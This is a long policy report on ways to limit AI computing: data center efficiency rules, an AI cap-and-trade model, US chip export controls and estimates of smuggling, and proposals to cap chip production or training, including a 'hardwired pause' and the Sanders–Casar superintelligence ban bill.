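The government now wants to cut the law back to what the EU requires, as Oder (2026) explains in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*. Its draft of June 2026 would give data centers more time to meet the efficiency rules and switch to renewable power, according to Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026). The industry association Bitkom (2026) asked for further changes, including rules that match those elsewhere in Europe. Burtscher expected parliament to pass the bill in November, but in early December it was still in committee. The strict limits have not been in force long enough to show how they affect electricity use.

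A Fraunhofer ISI study found that looser standards could greatly increase data centers' electricity demand, according to Umweltinstitut München's *Studie*. That is plausible if the grid can supply the extra power. The government wants Germany's computing equipment to grow from about 2 GW to more than 4 GW by 2030. Another 2 GW of equipment needs 3 GW of supply at a PUE of 1.5 but 2.4 GW at 1.2, so the stricter limit would save 0.6 GW. But if the grid could supply only 2.4 GW, a PUE of 1.5 would leave room for 1.6 GW of equipment, and the stricter limit would add 0.4 GW of computing and save no electricity. New sites wait longer for power in Germany than in any other country in the Carnegie study, so extra computing is the more likely result in crowded areas such as Frankfurt.

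The EU has so far relied on disclosure. Since 2024, data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment have had to report their energy use, PUE, water use and heat reuse each year. Burtscher describes plans for a voluntary label that would grade sites from A to G for energy efficiency and show information on water use. A label might influence customers who care about their own emissions, but it would not limit the size or number of data centers.

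China sets numerical limits on PUE. A July 2024 action plan called for a national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. New large sites had to reach 1.25, or 1.2 in government-designated national computing hubs. Several of those hubs are in the cooler north and west, where sites need less energy for cooling. The limits apply only to the building, so they don't make up for less efficient chips.

Singapore ties efficiency to growth. Its 2024 roadmap offered at least 300 MW of new capacity and asked all data centers to reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower within ten years. Singapore also has a standard for running data centers at 26°C or warmer, which officials expect to save 2% to 5% of cooling energy for each extra degree. The purpose of the policy is to fit more computing into a city with little land and few energy sources. A site that lowers its PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 can do 15% more computing with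 the same power.

Researchers have yet to isolate the effect of any of these rules on total computing. To do so, they would need to compare similar sites just above and below a size threshold, or similar regions with and without a limit. A fall in average PUE would not be enough evidence, because the average also falls when companies close small server rooms and move to the cloud.

### Do efficiency claims hide growing use?

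Gujral and colleagues accept that efficiency gains are real but argue that technology companies use them to make continued expansion look sustainable. They propose five questions for any such claim:

- Does it concern total use, or only use per unit of computing?
- Does it cover the whole system, including chip manufacturing, water and electronic waste?
- Do the savings reduce total demand, or do they pay for more computing?
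- Has the burden fallen, or has it moved to another place or stage?
- Does any binding rule turn the gains into a lower total?

Applying the questions to reports by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data center company Equinix shows that the companies emphasize efficiency and clean energy while their total use of resources grows. Google's data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 despite the company's sixfold gain in efficiency. Gujral and colleagues write that in such cases the claim "begins to function as greenwashing." They want companies to prove, before they build, that an expansion would lower total burdens, and they favor binding limits on energy, water and materials.

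Their criticism of the reports is convincing, since PUE doesn't measure how much electricity a company uses in total. It is harder to show that efficiency caused the growth. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites some direct evidence from Meta, which found that efficiency gains had encouraged new uses of AI and that its electricity demand for AI kept rising. But Google's total could have grown even faster with less efficient chips. Comparing this year's total with last year's can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much the company would have used without the gains.

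Defenders of efficiency point to the period from 2015 to 2022, when the work done in data centers increased by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20% to 70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT*. The energy needed for each unit of work therefore fell by 61% to 73%. Some of that work would not have been done without the efficiency gains, so the true saving was smaller than the fall in energy per unit suggests. Still, providing the same services with 2015 technology would have required far more electricity.

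Efficiency also reduces the harm from each task. *AI Cap-and-Trade* notes that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold. If a hospital uses AI to read a fixed number of scans, better software provides the same medical benefit with less electricity and pollution. Even when the saved power is used for more computing, society gets more answers for the same emissions. For people worried about climate or electricity bills, efficiency is useful but needs to be paired with a limit on total use. Cheaper computing does not help people who want to slow AI itself.

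### Tradable AI allowances

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes to reward efficiency through a market. Companies that use more than a certain amount of computing would receive free allowances each year for the power they use to answer customers' requests. Training would be exempt, on the grounds that limiting it would harm research. A company could sell allowances it doesn't need, save them for later years, or buy more, and it would pay a heavy penalty for using more power than its allowances cover.

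The formula for company *i* is:

**allowances = *Oᵢ* × *B* × *Cᵢ***

*Oᵢ* is the computing the company does. *B* is a benchmark for the power each calculation should need, which could be based on the best tenth of companies. *Cᵢ* is an adjustment that a regulator could raise for clean energy or lower for past violations.

Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computing, and two companies each do 100 units of computing. Both receive 100 allowances. The efficient company needs 80 and sells 20, while the inefficient one needs 125 and buys 25. If both double their computing, they receive twice as many allowances. Despite its name, the scheme would therefore cap power per unit of computing, and total power could still grow. This design is meant to keep companies from relocating to avoid the cost.

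The mathematical model behind the proposal has a company choose an amount of computing *x*. More computing improves its AI but costs *a* per unit. The company minimizes *x*^(−*k*) + *ax*, where the first term is the AI's remaining error and *k* measures how quickly computing reduces it. The best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If allowances trade at a price *b* per unit of computing, each unit the company uses is one it can't sell, so its cost rises to *a* + *b*:

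***x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))**

Computing always falls when *b* is positive. With *k* = 1 and an allowance price equal to a quarter of the original cost, it falls by 11%. A company that receives enough free allowances can end up better off than before.

The result depends on treating a company's allowances as fixed, but under the allocation formula they grow with its computing. If *E* is the power the company needs per calculation, including that link changes the cost of another unit of computing from *a* + *b* to *a* + *b*(1 − *BC*/*E*). For a company exactly at the benchmark, with *C* = 1, the scheme then has no effect on how much computing it does. The efficient company in the example above would face a cost 6% below the original and do about 3% more computing, while the inefficient one would do about 2% less. Basing allowances on average use over several years would delay this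 effect but not remove it.

The model's assumptions also rule out the Jevons paradox. Its elasticity of demand is 1/(*k* + 1), which is always below 1, so greater efficiency can never increase total energy use. The model also doesn't include how the allowance price is determined. If the benchmark were easy to meet, most companies would have allowances to spare and the price would fall toward zero.

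The scheme proposed in *AI Cap-and-Trade* is also meant to help universities and small companies, which could sell allowances to less efficient rivals. But a startup below the computing threshold would receive no allowances to sell. *AI Cap-and-Trade* acknowledges two broader objections, that regulation could slow innovation and that limits on AI could weaken national security. Allowances that grow with use make both objections less serious, but they also make the scheme a much weaker limit. To reduce total power use, a regulator would have to fix the number of allowances in advance. A company that wanted to expand would then have to buy allowances from another company or become more efficient.

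## Restricting who can buy advanced chips

Efficient chips get more computing out of the same electricity, so a government can hold back a rival by denying it those chips. Export controls forbid companies to sell specified goods to specified countries or buyers, or require a license for each sale. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit China's access to AI chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make both. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. The controls probably explain much of why its share isn't larger, though Chinese AI companies also have far less money to spend.

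### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need a license and who gets one. For AI chips it uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800.

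A threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that stay under it. The first rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance per square millimeter of silicon. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with only as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. That is about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's newer B300 costs about $16,000 per H100-equivalent. (The H20 was better value for answering users' requests, which depends heavily on memory speed.)

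High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Without it, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's supply, and BIS has restricted sales to China since December 2024.

Controls on chipmaking machines limit China's ability to make its own chips. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan on these controls, as the policy institute American Action Forum notes, because companies there make some of the machines that are hardest to replace.

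Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC uses American machines and software, so it needs a license to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced chip is meant for a data center unless its designer is on an approved list or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

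### From October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines to make them |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds and widens the rules' scope |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
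| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for the H20 |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| 2026 | It lets stronger chips into China in return for a share of the revenue |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

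The reversals had more to do with trade than with AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia's sales resume so that China would restart shipments of essential industrial materials, SemiAnalysis reports. Under the 2026 deal, the US Treasury takes 25% of the revenue from each sale, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by the data company WireScreen.

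The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could generally rent one in another country. Now a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

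Further restrictions look likely. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the same issue in early December.

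### American and Chinese shares of compute

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of AI compute and China about 10%. It bases these shares mainly on customs records, which works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 (2026), puts China's share of chips at 18%. China's share of compute is lower because its chips are weaker. Customs records can miss chips that enter China through a third country.

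Other estimates of the gap are somewhat larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, and WireScreen puts it at 10 to 1. Worldwide compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so at that rate a country with between a seventh and a tenth of America's compute is 2.1 to 2.4 years behind.

Export controls are not the only reason China has less AI computing power than the United States. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they could not have matched American spending even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. The American share of new compute also rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, when the rules were formally looser than a year earlier. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022, the same year as the controls, so they can't be used to compare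 China's share before and after.

But Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, shelved its plan to sell AI chips around the world because it couldn't meet demand at home. The supply of chips therefore limits Chinese computing now, even if companies have the money to buy more.

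### Why China can't make enough chips

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the two companies produce:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

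Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of its range of uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations also arrived at 4%. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production, according to Feith of the Hudson Institute. Its figures for Huawei's output are lower, equivalent in performance to 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chip production. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The memory control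 has therefore taken about two years to have its full effect.

Export controls on chipmaking machines limit how advanced China's own chips can be. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for TSMC. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

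Epoch AI separates the two causes by estimating what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and does 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte, which multiply to a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand, Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. More memory alone will therefore help Huawei less and less.

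The forecast for 2030 is much less certain. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Counting operations probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips in one respect, because their software is less mature and they spend more time idle. But the chips compare better on memory speed, which often matters more when a model is generating an answer, so the count probably understates their performance there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses H100-equivalents and warns that operations per second alone don't give a complete picture.

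### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

The estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 relies on satellite images and chip sales. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how Epoch AI arrived at it:

1. Researchers identified the cooling units on satellite images and calculated how much heat they could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.
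2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or fans that were turning. Three of the four buildings were running.
3. They allowed for empty racks, using a reported occupancy of about 76% for the area. That left 170 MW in use.
4. They worked out which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. The likely contents were 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
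5. They converted the chips to H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76. The total was 81,000.

Any of these steps could be wrong, and the 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has also raised its figure for the American site since making the comparison. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November, which would give Horinger 5.5% of its capacity, or between 2% and 10% across the confidence interval. The conclusion still holds, because even the top of that range is only about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

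Comparing one pair of sites is weak evidence about two countries, since China could have spread its chips over more places. Cottier and Bye partly checked this by searching China's main data center regions, and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is still a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

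### Using more electricity instead of better chips

China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The large campus in Johor, Malaysia, needs only 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, presumably because it has recent American chips, so the same computing takes about 2.6 times as much power at Horinger.

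A million H100-equivalents need 0.8 GW at Johor's efficiency and 2.1 GW at Horinger's. The extra 1.3 GW costs about $850 million a year in electricity, at the American price of $75 per MWh, and another $1.2 billion a year for buildings and electrical equipment. Together these add about a quarter to the cost of the computing, an increase a government can pay if it considers AI a national priority.

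It can't run chips it doesn't have, however. In general:

**compute = the smaller of (chips available) and (power ÷ power per chip)**

Suppose one country has efficient chips and little spare power, while another has four times as much power but only Huawei's 2026 output:

| | Efficient chips, little power | Inefficient chips, ample power |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 5 GW | 20 GW |
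| Power per H100-equivalent | 0.8 kW | 2.1 kW |
| What the power could run | 6.3 million | 9.5 million |
| Chips available, in H100-equivalents | 10 million | 0.88 million |
| Computing capacity | 6.3 million | 0.88 million |

The second country has enough electricity to run more computing than the first, but it has a seventh as much because it lacks chips. Its chips use only 1.8 GW, so another 20 GW of power plants would not increase its compute, while doubling chip production would double it. The first country has the chips but needs more power to run them.

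Huawei can also connect more chips into one system. Its Atlas 950 will link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This helps with models too large for a few weak chips, but data takes longer to cross such a large system, and each system uses thousands of scarce chips.

### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and its competitors, which gives those suppliers revenue and experienced users. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were running popular models in 2025 and starting to be used in training. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao say demand for affordable AI services could also accelerate the shift to Chinese chips, while tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing.

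DeepSeek, the developer of some of China's best-known models, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In 2025 it still answered most requests on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

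Training seems to be moving to Chinese chips more slowly. WireScreen counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it has since trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Supporters of controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and that Huawei already sells everything it can make, so more customers can't raise its output until it gets more memory and better chipmaking machines. This is a good reply for the next few years, but it depends on the controls on memory and machines. A country that restricted only finished chips would give its rival's chip industry a protected market while leaving that industry free to expand.

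The reply is weaker for software, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's programming tools, which Huawei can then fix. Those improvements would remain even if the controls ended.

Selling more American chips would slow this shift but would also increase China's computing power. CFR calculates that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would provide more computing power than three years of Huawei's current output.

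### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Public allegations alone account for nearly 300,000. About 160,000 of the estimated total arrived in 2024 and three times as many, 480,000, in 2025.

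SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the figure higher, at more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China by December 2026. At 0.8 kilowatts each, that would be as many as 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or fewer if many of the chips are older. This estimate covers almost a year more than the lower one, so the two may be compatible.

One failure at a chip factory may have mattered more than smuggling had by then. TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that together they have as much computing power as about 1 million H100s.

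Renting chips through the cloud could be as large a source of compute. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's available compute by more than 60%. Such renting was mostly legal until November. The new rule could stop much of it, but has been in force for less than three weeks.

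Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 but only 3% of the world's. Without them, China's share of the world's compute would have been about 6% instead of 9%. The controls have therefore left China far behind despite extensive smuggling. Better enforcement could widen the gap considerably, especially as China's stock of foreign memory runs out.

### Do controls teach rivals to need less?

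Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a reason to get more out of each chip. Chan described several of their methods in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computing needed to handle long texts by having the model compare each word with only some of the others. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, developed another form of attention that can process a million tokens with much less memory and computing.

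But more efficient methods don't close the gap if both sides can use them. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so American companies can adopt them, as the Chinese developer Z.ai has already done with DeepSeek's. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a country with seven times as many chips still has a sevenfold advantage.

The objection is stronger if the aim is to keep a rival below a fixed level of capability, because each improvement in efficiency lets it reach that level with fewer chips. But the shortage of advanced chips also hurts Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

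### The effect on the world total

Export controls have changed who holds AI computing far more than how much of it exists. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, when the controls began. Growth might have been faster without them, but probably not by much. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) considers chip production a binding constraint on the AI buildout. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell nearly every chip that the controls keep from China to another customer.

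The same is true of memory. HBM that Samsung doesn't sell to a Chinese company can go into an American chip, which does 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as a Chinese one. The memory control may therefore slightly increase the world's compute.

Controls on chipmaking machines are different because they prevent factories in China from making additional chips, but the resulting loss of computing power has been small. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million, and growth of 2.6 times brings it to 57 million a year later. If Huawei had made twice as many chips in 2026 without taking memory from anyone else, the world would have reached its year-end total about six days sooner, or about seven weeks sooner with ten times as many. The loss could grow in the 2030s if the controls keep China from building an industry as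 large as TSMC's.

Displacement could also fall if power becomes scarcer than chips in the United States, as Morgan Stanley expects. Chips that can't be sold to China, which has electricity to spare, might then sit unused in American warehouses. So far, most such chips have probably found buyers with enough power to run them. The 3 million H200s in CFR's example would need at least 2.4 GW, so keeping them in the United States would add to the load on its grid.

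Restricting who can buy advanced chips is one of the most effective ways for a government to gain an advantage over China. It does little to reduce total computing, which would require limits on how many chips the world makes or how developers use them. Parrack argues that it would benefit AI safety indirectly, because a ninefold lead in compute would let the United States slow its most advanced research without falling behind.

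## Capping chip production and AI training directly

Many people who want to slow AI for safety reasons prefer limits on chip production or use to limits on buildings or electricity, because chip limits would reduce the world's total compute. A data center ban leaves the chip factories running, and buyers can install the chips in another country or in an older building. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that a moratorium on new data centers isn't enough and that governments need to "target the chips themselves." Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

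No government has tried to cap AI chip production or AI training. The evidence for such caps consists of engineering analysis and comparisons with other controlled technologies.

### Who makes the chips

An advanced AI chip depends on four steps that very few companies can perform, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
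|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines |
| Fabrication | A factory builds processors on silicon wafers | TSMC, in almost all cases |
| Memory | Factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | A factory joins the processor to its memory | Mostly TSMC, with no alternative at similar scale |

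The EUV machines used to make advanced chips cost about $200 million each and are as easy to trace as the companies. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that the machines can be disabled remotely and concludes that a pause button partly exists already. But disabling them would also stop production of advanced phone and computer processors, and would not affect AI chips already sold.

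A more selective halt is possible because AI chips differ from other chips made in the same factories. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence and argues that inspectors could let a factory keep making phone chips while checking that it makes no AI chips. Gaming processors are harder to classify because they can also train AI models. However, they lack the fast links and large memory that make AI chips good at training, so anyone evading the halt would need many more of them.

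China is the main exception to this concentration, but Huawei's 2026 output is only about 1.5% of the world's roughly 57 million H100-equivalents. A halt that left China out would still stop nearly all growth at first, but China's share would rise every year.

Production caps are powerful because they act on the growth rate. The world added about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Suppose governments held output at that level, or stopped it, while no chips wore out:

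| World stock at year end, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.6 times a year | 57 | 148 | 385 | 1,002 |
| Output stays at the 2026 level | 57 | 92 | 127 | 162 |
| Production stops | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |

Just freezing chip output would leave the world after three years with a sixth of the compute it would otherwise have, a delay of almost two years. Little production would shift elsewhere, because nobody outside the existing supply chain could replace the missing chips soon.

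### What the proposals would limit

A cap on training runs limits how many calculations a developer may use to train one model. Existing laws use such thresholds only to trigger other duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and California applies its frontier AI law above 10²⁶.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a hundredth of one of the largest recent runs. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach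 the training limit, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year as the year before to get the same result, a training run at the legal limit would match today's largest models after a little over four years. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that would make training more efficient. Such research is much harder to police than a cluster of chips, because a researcher can work out a better method on paper.

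Registration and monitoring would let governments enforce a cap without reducing the number of chips. In Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their compute and allow inspectors to count chips and audit data centers. Training would happen only in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarizes the timetable: an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and a restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project accepts that superintelligence will come eventually, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, and wants to use the delay to prepare.

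Chips could also enforce a limit themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a chip that stops working without a valid license. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The chip then checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. Each random number has 128 bits, so the chance that an old license fits a new request is about 1 in 10²⁵ even after 36 trillion licenses. The scheme would not cover the tens of millions of existing chips, because manufacturers would have to build it into new ones.

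Other proposals regulate the AI companies instead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share spent on serving customers rises to 51%. They think a company could cheat their basic accounting method, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, want the United States and China to give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Both approaches could start sooner than controls that require new hardware, but they cover only companies that a government already knows about, and they don't stop the stock of chips from growing.

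### The hardwired pause

The most ambitious recent plan combines a production ban with a replacement. In October 2026 the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday at Berkeley, published a report on what it calls a "hardwired pause." Krueger is a coauthor. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) quotes the report's main claims.

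Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models quickly and cheaply but are designed to be of little use for training a new frontier model, even if stolen. Governments would gradually retire most or all of the existing chips that can train models. People could keep using AI at roughly its current level while development stopped for a decade or more.

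The HC1, made by the startup Taalas, is a crude version of such a chip. It has the numbers that define one model etched into its silicon. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that it runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16,960 tokens a second on about 200 watts, roughly 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs. The chip designer AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas. Any change to the model requires a new chip, apart from small add-ons called adapters. This is a serious commercial risk while better models appear every few months, but a pause would remove it.

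Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and some leading models have a trillion or more. If each chip holds 8 billion parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that building a 120-billion-parameter model into silicon in the most straightforward way would require $6 billion of photomasks, the stencils for printing circuits. The paper's design stores the model in the pattern of metal wires, which cuts that cost by a factor of 112, to about $54 million. A large company could afford that, but the design has only been simulated, and nobody has shown that factories could make enough of these chips to supply the whole world.

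### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would regulate AI systems more than chips. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

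*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Current models already beat most people at many tasks, so a court that read the first definition literally might find that it bans products already on sale. A compute threshold is cruder, but a developer can tell before training whether a run will exceed it.

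In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" on the day it was announced, but the trade publication MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it. No vote has been reported since. Like Sanders's separate bill on data centers, it would have to start again in the new Congress in January. Krueger expects a warmer reception then and quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI to top the Democratic agenda "on day one."

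### Can governments find the existing chips?

Krueger writes that more than 99.9% of existing AI chips "could be located and governed." The figure is the working group's own estimate, and no inspection has tested it. Most of the chips would be easy to count, but the last few percent would be difficult. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, so inspectors could visit their sites and compare the chips there with the manufacturers' sales records.

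Because of smuggling, American sales records alone can't locate 99.9% of chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips in China could make up as much as 3.3% of the world's stock. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists the number of smuggled chips among the questions still unanswered after a Senate hearing on December 3. If China joined the pause, its government could look for chips too, and equipment that draws more than a gigawatt is hard to hide from the country that supplies the electricity. That makes the 99.9% figure believable if China cooperates fully, though it is very doubtful otherwise.

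The missing fraction matters a great deal. Suppose an evader wanted a model trained with ten times as much compute as one of today's largest, and spent three times as much again on experiments. The project would need 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. With each chip doing 400 trillion a second:

| Share of chips never found | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat a 10²⁶ training run | Time for the larger project |
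|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57,000 | 7 weeks | 5.6 years |
| 1% | 570,000 | 5 days | 7 months |
| 3.3% | 1.9 million | 1.5 days | 2 months |

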